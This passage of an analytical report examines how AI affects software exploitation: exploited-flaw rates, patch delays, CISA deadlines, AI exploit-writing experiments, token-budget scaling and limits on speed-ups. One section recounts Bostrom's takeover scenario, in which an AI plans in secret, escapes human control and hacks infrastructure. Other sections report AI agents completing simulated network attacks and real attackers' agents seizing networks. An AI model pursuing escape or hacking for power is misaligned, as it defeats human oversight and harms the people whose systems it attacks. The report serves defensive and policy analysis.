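That share has been steady only recently. Garrity divides the number of flaws added to VulnCheck's catalogue in each half-year by the number of CVE records published in that period. This ratio fell from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, when newly exploited flaws rose by 10% and CVE records by 45%.

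If the total number of flaws is growing fast, even a steady exploited share would mean many more exploited flaws. If the share was still 1.4% in mid-November, attackers had exploited about 1,400 flaws in 2026. Only 495 of those came in the first half, so the monthly number would have risen from about 80 then to about 200 since. If Clubic was repeating VulnCheck's figure from the summer, the 1.4% does not cover the autumn.

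At least up to June, attackers exploited almost none of the additional flaws, partly because they need only a few. Two PaperCut flaws were enough to break into 395 organisations, and an attacker with that many victims has little need for more flaws. The most useful flaws are in software that many organisations run and that anyone can reach online. A third of the flaws VulnCheck added in early 2026 were in content management systems, the programs that run websites, and most of those were in WordPress plugins.

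Attackers also prefer flaws and exploits that have already worked for somebody. In some of the networks it took over, the PaperCut actor used two Windows flaws from 2021 that the victims had never patched. New exploits are less dependable. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed exploits for the PHP flaws appeared within days of the October patches, but most did not work and were probably AI-generated. An attacker with a proven exploit doesn't have to spend time sorting through them.

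Attackers often don't need an exploit. Moses describes a years-long Russian state-sponsored campaign that came to rely mainly on what appeared to be misconfigured network devices, while its use of vulnerabilities declined. Such a device is as useful to an attacker as an exploit, and a stolen or guessed password is often better because its use looks normal. AI can make exploits easier to develop, but these alternatives may still take less effort.

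#### Could the catalogues be missing the attacks?

The low share might instead reflect gaps in the records. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded in September that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation. Its monthly count of exploited flaws was about 70% higher in 2026 than in 2025, but disclosures roughly doubled over the same period, so the exploited share did not rise in Google's data either.

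Right-censoring explains part of the fall in VulnCheck's figure, because a surge of disclosures adds many flaws that may first be attacked after the data ends. The number of flaws exploited within 31 days is less affected, and it had not grown by June.

Some catalogues miss attacks. VulnCheck runs real, vulnerable machines as decoys, and in the first half of 2026 it saw attackers use 61 of the 495 newly exploited flaws against them. CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. VulnCheck's own catalogue is broader, and 79 sources each supplied the first evidence for at least one flaw in it.

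The first half of 2026 had about 35,000 CVE records, and 2.7% of them would be about 955 exploited flaws. For gaps in VulnCheck's data to account for the whole decline, it would have to have missed about 460 of these, nearly as many as it found, after missing far fewer in 2023. Missing so many seems unlikely for mass attacks, which reach decoys and leave obvious traces. It is more plausible for attacks on a few chosen victims, like many of the zero-day attacks that Bilge and Dumitras found in old records.

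## How long defenders take to fix and install

A flaw stays exploitable on a machine until the vendor releases a fix and the machine's owner installs it. The vendor's delay runs from the report of the flaw to the release of the fix, and the owner's delay runs from that release to installation.

Unpatched software is now the most common way into an organisation. Intruders got in through a vulnerability in 31% of the breaches in a yearly study by the telecoms company Verizon, according to Tenable's summary, *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026).

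### From report to fix

A vendor first reproduces the reported problem and finds its cause. Developers then write a patch, adapt it to the older versions that customers still run, and test that it breaks nothing else. Writing the patch may be the quickest part, since the systems in DARPA's final took 45 minutes on average to produce one. A finished patch often has to wait for a release date. Microsoft ships most of its patches on the second Tuesday of the month, so a finished patch waits about two weeks on average.

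Lbath and colleagues measured the time from report to release in a sample of 1,417 advisories from ZDI, which gives vendors a 120-day deadline. The median was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. These medians fall just short of the deadline, so they probably reflect how much time vendors have more than how much they need. They also exclude flaws that vendors have not fixed, so the typical wait is longer than the medians.

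The median in the latest quarter was 148 days, the highest in the series. This could be an early sign that the surge of reports in 2026 is overwhelming vendors, but the median is based on only 28 fixed flaws over six weeks.

Google's Chrome developers are faster. Their median time to fix a flaw reported by outsiders was 50 days in 2020–23, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. For reports that credit an AI with finding the flaw, the median was 16 to 26 days. Those reports may more often include an input that triggers the flaw, which saves the developers from reproducing it themselves, or the developers may have prioritized them.

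AI can also write fixes for real software. By October 2025, Google's CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. OpenAI reports that 0.53% of the fixes from the Defense Factory, its patching system for partner organisations, were rolled back. The ZDI medians have not fallen since either system appeared.

### Which reports get fixed

A median time to fix does not account for reports that nobody acts on. Lbath and colleagues compared several programmes by how many reports led to a fix.

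| Programme | How it finds or sends reports | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz (2021) | Google's fuzzing service, built into projects' own workflow | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
| Project Zero (2019–21) | Selected reports from human researchers | 376 | 93% |
| Big Sleep | Selected reports from Google's AI agent | 87 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | Selected reports from a system in DARPA's contest | 62 | 58% |
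| syzbot (2019–23) | Bulk reports from fuzzing the Linux kernel | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
| Patch the Planet | Bulk reports through the security firm Trail of Bits | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, checked by an outside firm | Bulk reports from AI | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | Bulk reports from AI | 3,216 | 5% |
| XBOW (to June 2025) | AI agent reporting through the bounty platform HackerOne | 1,060 | 12% |

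Developers fixed 58–94% of the selected reports sent to outside maintainers, compared with 5–26% of those sent in bulk. Syzbot's 26% predates AI finders, so AI did not originally cause the low share. The programmes also differ in the software they examine, the severity of their findings and the age of the reports. Many of Anthropic's reports were still recent when Lbath and colleagues counted, so developers will probably fix more of them.

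False reports only partly explain why so few reports lead to fixes. HackerOne's client organisations judged 72% of XBOW's 886 closed reports to be genuine, yet only 130 of its 1,060 reports had led to a fix. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and even when a report is correct, maintainers need time to understand it, fix the flaw and release the update.

Finding flaws seems to help most when the finder can also change the code. Three vendors that searched their own software shipped many times more fixes than before, although we can't tell from that how many flaws remain. When finders send bulk reports to other people's projects, a disclosure deadline can pass before a patch is available, and publishing the details then helps attackers more than it helps users.

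### From fix to installation

An organisation that receives a patch has to find the affected machines, test the patch with its other software and often restart the machines. A hospital or factory may have to wait for a planned shutdown. Xiao and colleagues point out that industrial controls, medical devices and small internet-connected devices often have fixed maintenance periods, guarantees of continuous operation, or built-in software that only the manufacturer can change.

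Most measurements of this delay come from companies that monitor other organisations' machines. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) describes a study by the credit-rating agency Moody's. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* uses more than a billion records from over 10,000 organisations. Qualys and Tenable both sell tools for managing vulnerabilities, and both contributed to Verizon's study.

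| Source | Population | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon, in Tenable's summary | Known exploited flaws in organisations that Verizon studied | Median of 43 days in 2025, up from 32 the year before |
| Moody's, in Poireault's account | Flaws disclosed in the two years to February 2026 | Median of 87 days for exploited flaws, 107 for others |
| Qualys | Machines with a flaw in CISA's catalogue, 2025 | 63% unpatched a week after CISA's listing, 33% after 21 days, 12% after 90 days |
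| Xiao and colleagues | Computers enrolled in Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's managed update service | Patch offered to 90% in about 7 days, forced restart on day 11 |

These figures measure different things. About half of the machines in the Qualys data had the patch 13 days after CISA's listing, by interpolation, whereas Moody's counted from disclosure, which can be earlier. The result also depends on whether an analyst counts machines or organisations. If a company patches 99 of its 100 machines within a week and the last one after three months, the typical machine took at most a week but the company took three months to finish.

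Verizon's median of 43 days probably covers only the flaws that organisations finished fixing. Paubox, an email company, describes it as the median time to fully resolve an exploited flaw, and says organisations fully resolved just 26% of such flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. If the other 74% were still open, the median for all exploited flaws would be unknown.

A heavier workload may explain some of the slowdown. According to Tenable, organisations had nearly 50% more flaws from CISA's catalogue to patch in 2025. In the Qualys data, annual repairs rose from 73 million in 2022 to 473 million in 2025, partly because the data covered more organisations. The share of machines still unpatched after a week rose from 56% to 63%. The workload continued to grow in 2026, when Microsoft set records for the number of security updates in three consecutive months.

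A few neglected machines can stay vulnerable for months. Qualys found that the average time to patch Spring4Shell, a 2022 flaw in a toolkit for Java programs, was 5.4 times the median. It blames forgotten servers, laptops away from the office and machines whose owners kept postponing the patch. For a flaw in Cisco's network equipment that attackers had been using for 30 days before disclosure, even the median time to patch was 232 days.

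Automatic updates help but are not instant. Lbath and colleagues cite research on 8.4 million vulnerable machines in which silent updates took 27 days to reach half of them, and manual updates took 41. The Autopatch figure is faster, but a computer that has been offered a patch may still be waiting for a restart, so the share protected after seven days could be well below 90%.

### Who loses most from a faster exploit

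If administrators patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every *h* days, the share still unpatched after *t* days is (1/2)^(*t*/*h*). The table compares a slow group (*h* = 40) with a fast one (*h* = 2).

| Exploit ready after | Unpatched in the slow group | Unpatched in the fast group |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 59% | 0.003% |
| 5 days | 92% | 18% |
| 5 hours | 99.6% | 93% |

Cutting exploit development from 30 days to five hours less than doubles attackers' targets in the slow group. In the fast group, it increases them from 3 machines in 100,000 to 93 in 100. People who patch slowly were already exposed to exploits that took a month to develop, so AI mainly reduces protection for those who patch quickly.

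Quick patching still protects against attackers who start late. The mass attack on PaperCut servers began about five days after the company's advisory, which corresponds to the middle row. At that point, the slow group would have about five times as many unpatched machines as a fast group of the same size.

Patching slows down over time. In the Qualys data, the number of unpatched machines halved about every 16 days for the first three weeks after listing, but only about every 47 days from then until day 90. If the early rate had continued, less than 2% of machines would have been unpatched after 90 days, but 12% still were, so an attacker with an old exploit can still find plenty of targets.

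Users lose more time when a fix is public before the release that contains it. In the Firefox tests, the median gap for the 18 patches was 19 days. With that gap, if an attacker starts from the source change and needs five days, nobody can have installed the patch yet, so even in the fast group all users are exposed instead of 18%. Lbath and colleagues report that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each release came out.

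### Shorter deadlines and faster releases

The US government has responded by giving agencies less time to fix the most dangerous flaws. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a compulsory directive to civilian federal agencies, took effect on 10 June. It sorts flaws by whether the affected machine is publicly exposed, whether CISA lists the flaw as exploited, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether they gain partial or total control.

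The shortest deadline CISA sets for US federal agencies to fix a flaw is three days. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, it applies to a listed flaw on a publicly exposed machine if attackers can automate the attack or gain total control. It also covers some unlisted flaws on exposed machines, and some listed flaws on other machines, if attackers can do both. Less urgent flaws have deadlines of 14 or 60 days, or can wait for the next system upgrade. *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026) reports that CISA previously gave agencies 14 to 21 days for most exploited flaws. Agencies can also meet the three-day deadline by switching off the affected system or taking it off the internet.

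Most flaws are not urgent under these rules. Paubox reports that CISA examined one large agency and found that 1% of its vulnerabilities fell under the three-day deadline, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade. This division of effort makes sense if attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, but the agency still has to identify correctly which 1% to fix first.

CISA listed October's exploited PHP flaws on Monday, 26 October, and gave federal agencies until that Thursday to address them (DiMolfetta, 2026). The deadline was three days after the listing but eight days after the patches came out, and GreyNoise had seen related activity even before the patches. In some cases, agencies must also check whether an intruder got in before they patched (CISA, 2026), because a patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside.

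Nobody can yet measure whether the directive works. It gave agencies 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to comply in full. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same deadline for its matching rules. Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust told SecurityWeek that the directive concentrates too much on individual flaws. He wants agencies to remove unnecessary access rights as well, so that an intruder who compromises one machine gains less access. BeyondTrust sells products for this, but his argument applies however quickly exploits appear.

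Browser makers are shortening the time that finished fixes wait for a release. Mozilla used to ship a major version of Firefox every four weeks, with one scheduled smaller release in between. It announced weekly smaller releases because finished fixes sometimes waited weeks (Meehan, *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151*, 2026). Mozilla then moved major versions to a two-week cycle from 1 September (*Firefox new release cadence and what to expect*, 2026). Chrome is making the same change, according to TechSpot.

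Releasing weekly instead of every two weeks cuts the average time a finished fix waits for release from about seven days to three and a half, if the fix goes into the next release. Lbath and colleagues found no measurements of whether more frequent releases protect users. Three and a half days is still plenty of time to develop an exploit that takes hours, and each user still has to restart the browser to apply the fix.

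Vendors that now take about 100 days on ZDI reports would miss the 30-day disclosure deadlines planned by Project Zero and Anthropic. Even Chrome would miss a 30-day deadline on its typical outside report, though it would meet it on its typical AI-credited report. Linux maintainers go further and ask people to treat any flaw found with a language model as already public. If vendors can't keep up, shorter deadlines will make more flaws public before they are patched.

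### The cost of haste

Defenders take time to test patches because a bad one can stop the systems it was supposed to protect. On 17 November 2026, a network that the US National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified communications went offline. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed work to patch the PHP flaws, after which some systems did not restart as expected (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). Several other sources gave the same cause, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. The NSA said only that the outage happened during scheduled routine maintenance.

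Both accounts could be true, since routine maintenance often includes patching. The outage is weak evidence that a three-day deadline is too short, because it came 27 days after the PHP patches and CISA's directive does not apply to national security systems. But if a patch can stop a network after nearly four weeks to prepare, less preparation will presumably make such failures more common.

Other outages that month have no known connection to security patches. Microsoft traced its 11 November outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had been installing since the summer, but did not say what the fix was for. The government and the affected companies reported no evidence of a link between the outages or of a cyberattack. Clayton nevertheless expects more "glitches, gaps, interruptions in service" (Francis, 2026, *Trump Spy Chief Gives Chilling Warning About More Outages*).

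Patches can also fail without causing an outage. Lbath and colleagues cite one study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw. In another, 3% of automated security updates to a project's third-party code broke the project's build, the process that turns source code into a working program. Developers usually notice a broken build before users do, so 3% is not an outage rate. Broken builds are still a reason to test updates automatically and reserve emergency installation for flaws attackers are likely to use.

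### Fewer flaws to patch

If programmers avoid creating a flaw, nobody has to rush to install a fix. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java normally prevent buffer overflows and similar errors, either by rejecting the faulty code during compilation or by stopping the program before it accesses the wrong memory.

Lbath and colleagues graded 15 defences. Their strong evidence for memory-safe languages comes from Android and concerns new code. Old programs contain millions of lines of C, but researchers have so far used language models to translate into safe Rust only programs of a few thousand lines at most. One vendor used AI to help prove that 239 entry points in 123 code libraries could not crash, but the proofs cover only inputs up to a limited size.

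Developers can also remove code that outsiders don't need to reach. In one study, tailoring the Linux kernel to a particular system's needs removed 50–85% of the code exposed to attack. In OpenSSH, a widely used remote-access program, a vendor used a language model to remove a fifth of the code that outsiders can reach before logging in. Separating parts of a program limits the damage from flaws that remain. After Chrome began keeping websites in separate processes, reports of flaws that let one site read another's data fell from nine to two in six months.

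No one has published a test of any of the 15 defences against attackers who use AI. Memory-safe languages should stop many of the browser and kernel exploits that models wrote in laboratory tests, because those mostly relied on memory errors. They don't prevent mistakes in login rules, or stop a program from accepting commands it should never take from a stranger. The PaperCut attackers, for example, succeeded against software written in Java, which is a memory-safe language.

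## Whether more reasoning shortens the time to an attack

Suppose an attacker already knows which machines have a flaw and how to reach them. If software attack is mainly a matter of reasoning, then with those targets and that access held fixed, more or better reasoning should bring a working attack sooner. The reasoning can come from people or from AI models. The time from learning of a flaw to attacking with it is

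*T* = *R* + *W*,

where *R* is the time the attacker spends studying the flaw and designing and testing an exploit, and *W* is everything else, such as waiting for a victim to open an email. More reasoning can shrink *R*, but that makes little difference to *T* if *W* is large.

### Origins in writing about advanced AI

The idea appears in older arguments about how an AI could take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, lists six "superpowers" that Bostrom thought would matter most to such an AI. One is hacking, which the AI could use to steal hardware, money and infrastructure or to escape human control. Another is technology research, which could give it weapons and surveillance. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if the AI is substantially better at it than everyone else combined.

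In Bostrom's scenario, the AI first improves itself, then plans in secret, escaping human control if it needs to, and finally acts openly. Hacking suits the secret phase because a program can do it without factories or a body. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* calls Bostrom's argument the "standard" one and says such an AI could hack into human-built software across the world.

These passages concern what a vastly superior AI could do and don't estimate how long an exploit takes to write. But a fast takeover requires a short delay between working out how to do something and doing it. If every new ability took years to put into practice, people would have time to respond. Researchers can measure that delay in exploit writing.

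The reading-group guide also quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligent computer's advantage over people to a person's advantage over a mouse. Davis asks whether it might be more like the advantage of an elephant, which has a far larger brain than a mouse but has not taken over the world.

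### Cheap tests and clear answers

*Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* argues that exploitation is the ideal problem for an AI agent. A model has already absorbed the documented types of flaw, the usual ways of using each to take control of a program, and a great deal of source code. The remaining work is mostly searching for a combination that works.

The security researcher Sean Heelan (2026) writes in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that an agent searching for an exploit must be able to explore possible solutions without human help and must have a fast, accurate and automatic way to check them. If both conditions hold, an organisation's output depends on how many tokens it can buy rather than how many hackers it employs.

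Exploit writing meets both conditions. In some of Heelan's tests, the agent had to make a JavaScript interpreter start a command line, which the interpreter cannot normally do. The exploit worked if the test program received a network connection that only such a command line could open. Nobody had to manufacture anything or judge the quality of the result, and a working exploit costs nothing to copy.

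In *Winning the AI Cyber Race*, Epp, who created the Zero Day Clock, concludes that attackers have a built-in advantage because their results are easy to check. Epp likewise writes in a statement on the Zero Day Clock that "Offense has the cheapest verifier." The argument starts from a rule proposed by Jason Wei of OpenAI, that the easier a task's results are to check, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. A finished sudoku takes seconds to check, but advice on diet may take years. An attacker can get a yes or no answer by checking whether a command line opened or whether the stolen data arrived.

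Defenders often get no clear answer about whether a detection was correct. Epp imagines a company that records a million events a day, ten of them malicious. A detector that catches 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will raise about 10 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones. Someone has to investigate all of them, and a model trained on those alarms would learn mostly from false ones.

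An attacker also has to show only that one thing works, while a defender has to show that nothing fails, which is why patches need so much testing. hsaghir (2026) makes the same distinction for ordinary programming, where running the tests is easy but making sure a change has broken nothing else is hard.

Epp's examples support the argument less well than his logic does. He compares a Google system that reconstructed break-ins from log files, with about 12% of its findings correct, and a Microsoft system that classified Windows drivers, with 98% correct. He attributes the gap to Microsoft's automatic checks, but the tasks also differ, and reconstructing a break-in is probably harder. He cites DARPA's contest as a sign that attackers are winning, but its competitors found and patched flaws and didn't have to write exploits.

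Attackers also can't easily check whether anyone has noticed them. An intruder knows at once that a command line has opened, but may never learn that it set off an alarm. Defenders can take advantage of this by planting false passwords that no honest user would try, one of several simple checks that Epp recommends. A reader commenting on the article points out that such checks are limited, because an intruder who uses a stolen password and ordinary administrative tools may not break any rule that a program could test.

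### Buying success with computation

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular measured how much a larger budget helps AI models on their private sets of attack tasks. AISI let each attempt use up to 50 million tokens, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than most tests allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

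The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. The first doubling takes 2 million extra tokens, while doubling again from 50 million would take another 50 million. Even so, an average attempt at AISI's limit cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

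The cost per success follows a different curve, falling as the token budget grows and then rising again. It starts high because almost every attempt fails on a tiny budget. It rises again when most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from ten models on 71 of these tasks, with five attempts at each. In every task, the model had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and it was told whether its answer was right. Success rates for all ten models were still rising at 50 million tokens. These results apply when a model can tell whether it has succeeded, which is a fair assumption for exploit writing but not for every task.

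Heelan's experiments come closer to real exploit development. In January 2026, he gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter, and set them six challenges with different goals and defences. Each agent had ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 a run with Opus 4.5. Together the agents wrote more than 40 different exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six challenges and Opus 4.5 solved four, most of them in under an hour.

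The hardest challenge needed more than the usual budget. GPT-5.2 had to write a file even though Heelan had removed the interpreter's file functions and enabled several defences that block the standard methods. It chained seven function calls through the code that runs when a program exits. The successful run used 50 million tokens, took just over three hours and cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the other runs alongside it.

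Heelan reports that his budget ran out before the models stopped making progress. His experiment did not vary the budget systematically, so it can't show how much each extra token contributed. QuickJS is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the interpreters in Chrome and Firefox. The agents used known gaps in the defences, as human exploit writers usually do, and did not discover a general way to defeat any of the defences.

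#### Why a larger budget can take longer

None of these tests directly measured whether an attack comes sooner. An attempt with more tokens is more likely to succeed, but it takes longer. At the pace of Heelan's hardest run, 100 million tokens would take more than six hours. The extra tokens save time mainly when a shorter attempt would have failed and left a person to do the work.

Running attempts in parallel saves time more directly. Suppose each attempt takes three hours and has a 10% chance of success. One agent trying repeatedly would need 30 hours on average, but 30 agents working at once would have a 96% chance of at least one success within three hours. Using 300 agents would hardly improve on that, because each attempt would still take three hours. Only a faster or more efficient model would then produce an exploit sooner.

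The drawback of splitting a fixed budget among several attempts is that each must be shorter. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting worked best for answering self-contained questions and worst for tasks in which the agent makes lasting changes on a computer. Exploit writing is the second kind of task, so an attacker with little money may do better with one long attempt.

### A larger budget or a better model

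Token budgets have grown and models have improved, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* lets readers compare the two effects. It estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. With the budget fixed at 2.5 million tokens, the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months across successive models since late 2024. A sevenfold increase is about 2.8 doublings, so a budget 20 times larger increased the horizon roughly as much as 13 months of progress in the models.

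The comparison is approximate because the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation. AISI says the longest task in the suite takes people 12 hours. It also found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 nearly always solved the longest tasks with only 2.5 million tokens, well ahead of the earlier trend. With these better models, the larger budget was almost unnecessary for those tasks.

Better models also make better use of extra tokens. The trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved on the attack tasks in three ways: they solved tasks that older ones could not, succeeded more often on tasks they could solve, and used fewer tokens when they succeeded. The first two gains were largest on the harder tasks. Using fewer tokens matters most for speed because it shortens the successful attempt.

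A large budget can't always make up for a weak model. In ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley's test on Chrome's JavaScript engine, every language model could reach or trigger the flaws it was given. But among Claude models, only Opus 4.6 and its successors made any progress towards controlling the engine's memory, according to Anthropic. Repeating an attempt a hundred times doesn't help if the model never produces the necessary idea. Anthropic gave every model the same number of tokens in its Firefox tests, so the large differences in success there also came from the models' abilities.

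How people organise the agents can also matter. Epp describes a test of attacks across several machines in which a single agent failed all ten times. When the researchers split the work between a coordinator and several assistants, nine of ten attempts partly succeeded.

#### Where the gains level off

McFadyen and colleagues tested five models on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens, and three were still improving at that limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off earlier, probably because it had reached a step it could not complete. Mythos Preview also levelled off early, because it had already completed most of the steps.

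An earlier version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 completed steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. No model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Performance on other kinds of work levels off sooner. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming in real projects, McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens and the score rose by only 0.3 percentage points. Being able to check an answer helps a model make use of a large budget, but doesn't guarantee that a larger budget will improve its results.

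### The fall that came before AI

Mandiant's average time-to-exploit fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 5 days in 2023. Lbath and colleagues point out that this fall happened before systems built on language models were finding vulnerabilities in real software. AI therefore can't explain it. Changes in how Mandiant selected its cases may explain much of the fall, and any remaining part must have causes that predate 2024.

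One likely cause is the trade in exploits. A news article quoted on Schneier's page *Entries Tagged "hacking"* reports that buying zero-days is easier than ever, and that most countries without the talent to develop them buy them instead. That saves buyers the development time. The article also quotes Semrau, a co-author of Mandiant's earliest study, as saying that criminals seeking money are more sophisticated than ever. Some have used zero-days to run profitable ransomware schemes. Better detection may also have contributed.

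These causes make AI a less likely explanation for the shorter times, but some of them still involve better reasoning. A criminal group that hires a specialist applies better reasoning to the same flaw, and a market lets many buyers use one expert's work. If attacks really did speed up before 2024, human expertise may have been the reason. Better detection, by contrast, can lower the average time without anyone attacking sooner.

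The later records fit the claim less well. Models improved greatly between 2024 and mid-2026, but the time from a CVE record to a CISA listing shows no trend. If writing exploits had been the main delay and many attackers had been using the new models, that time should have changed. A saving of a few hours wouldn't show up in these listings, so they are better evidence against a large *R* in typical attacks than against AI's ability to shrink it.

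### How much a faster exploit can save

Suppose an attack takes 30 days from disclosure, with 20 days spent writing the exploit and 10 on everything else. If AI makes writing the exploit 100 times as fast, that step takes 0.2 days, and the attack still takes 10.2 days.

| Speed of exploit writing | Writing | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 20 days | 10 days | 30 days |
| 10 times as fast | 2 days | 10 days | 12 days |
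| 100 times as fast | 0.2 days | 10 days | 10.2 days |
| 1,000 times as fast | 0.02 days | 10 days | 10.02 days |

If writing becomes *k* times as fast, the total is *W* + *R*/*k*, which can never fall below *W*. This is Amdahl's law. The hundredfold speed-up in writing makes the whole attack only about three times as fast. A further tenfold speed-up would save just over four hours, while halving the time the other steps take would save five days.

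The exploit can be an even smaller part of the total time. The PaperCut attackers began about four days after the advisory and broke into their first target within four hours. If those four hours of work had taken no time, the first break-in would have come only about 4% sooner.

#### When agents do the other steps

The other ten days could also shrink, because agents now do some of that work. The tasks in AISI's simulated networks include finding machines, moving between them and taking control. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, a newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. If agents cut the other steps from ten days to one, the attack in the table would take 1.2 days instead of 10.2.

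AISI cautions that its simulations had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms. Heelan considers the risk of detection a fundamental difference between developing an exploit and attacking a network, because an agent can test an exploit thousands of times on its own computer without risk, but one wrong action inside a victim's network may get it thrown out and reveal the whole operation.

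Suppose each action in a live network has a 2% chance of giving the intruder away. The chance of remaining undetected is then 36% after 50 actions and 13% after 100. Another attempt can only help in the laboratory, but in a live network it also adds to the risk of detection, so simply trying more things may do harm. Better reasoning can still help if it finds a route with fewer actions.

Heelan suggested watching for companies that sell agents to run large computer systems, because those agents face a similar problem. If an agent deletes a working database, it can't undo the mistake by trying again. In January, he knew of no company that had fully automated such work. By August, the PaperCut attackers' agents had taken full control of 12 networks, so some victims' defences are already weak enough for agents to succeed despite making mistakes.

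#### When defenders use the same models

Defenders can buy the same model reasoning as attackers. AISI used several leading models to attack its own systems, and every model found something worth fixing. AISI expects the models would have found more with larger budgets.

Once a flaw is public, though, equal improvements in reasoning may not help attackers and defenders equally. Suppose the attacker still needs 30 days, including 20 to write the exploit, and a company needs 40 days to install the patch. Five of the company's days go to analysis, which AI can speed up, and the other 35 go to approvals, planned shutdowns and restarts. The company is exposed for the last ten of its 40 days.

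If AI makes reasoning a hundred times as fast for both, the attacker needs 10.2 days and the company 35.05, so the exposure grows from 10 days to almost 25. The attacker gains more because reasoning took up more of the attacker's time. The result would reverse for a company that installs patches automatically and spends most of its time on analysis.

Some delays depend on decisions or access that more reasoning can't provide. For example, an attacker may save a zero-day for a valuable target. Oleg Kolesnikov of Microsoft writes on the Zero Day Clock's site that exploitation gives an attacker entry but is not itself the outcome.

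#### Theft from smart contracts

Stealing from smart contracts involves almost none of these other delays. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and transfers digital money automatically. Anyone can send it instructions, so an attacker doesn't have to find an exposed server or enter a private network, and a successful exploit moves the money at once.

Anthropic tested ten models on 405 smart-contract problems. Together, the models wrote working exploits for 207 of them, or 51%, and took $550.1 million in simulated funds. To rule out the possibility that the models were remembering answers, Anthropic also tested contracts that real attackers had robbed after the models' training data ended. Three models together exploited 19 of these, or 55.8%, worth up to $4.6 million.

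Every contract in that later set had a flaw that someone had already profited from, so the success rate doesn't apply to contracts in general. Anthropic also didn't steal real money, and a real thief would still have to hide and spend it. But *W* is close to zero up to the theft itself, so any time saved on reasoning should bring this kind of attack forward by almost the same amount. Faster reasoning does much less to speed up attacks on corporate networks, where an intruder needs access, patience and luck.

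### What software attack suggests about other technologies

AISI suggests that extra computation helps most in work such as programming and mathematics, where agents can check their results and recover from mistakes. In tests by McFadyen and colleagues, raising the budget for difficult mathematics problems from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3 points.

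A check must also be quick. As hsaghir notes, verifying that a drug treats a condition takes a clinical trial. A trial can give a clear answer, but patients need time to recover or fall ill. If a drug takes ten years to reach patients and researchers spend two of them designing the molecule, instant design still leaves eight years. AI could save more time by avoiding failed trials, but the successful trial would take as long as before.

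Physical production adds further delay. *AI and cheap weapons* warns most about weapons whose cost depends mainly on technical expertise, because AI can supply expertise more easily than materials. Exploits are an extreme case, since they need almost no materials. Most weapons also require a workshop, parts and tests that may break the prototype. Faster reasoning about exploits is therefore weak evidence about how soon an AI could build a new weapon. It is better evidence about other things that people can write, test and copy on a computer, such as trading programs, though a trading strategy that made money on past prices may fail on future ones.

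Software attacks also differ from the cases that matter most in Bostrom's argument, because attackers have had exploits for decades and faster development gives them the same kind of tool sooner. An exploit also loses value, since using it may reveal the flaw and, once a patch is out, each installation of it removes a target. A new kind of weapon could remain useful for years after others learn that it exists.

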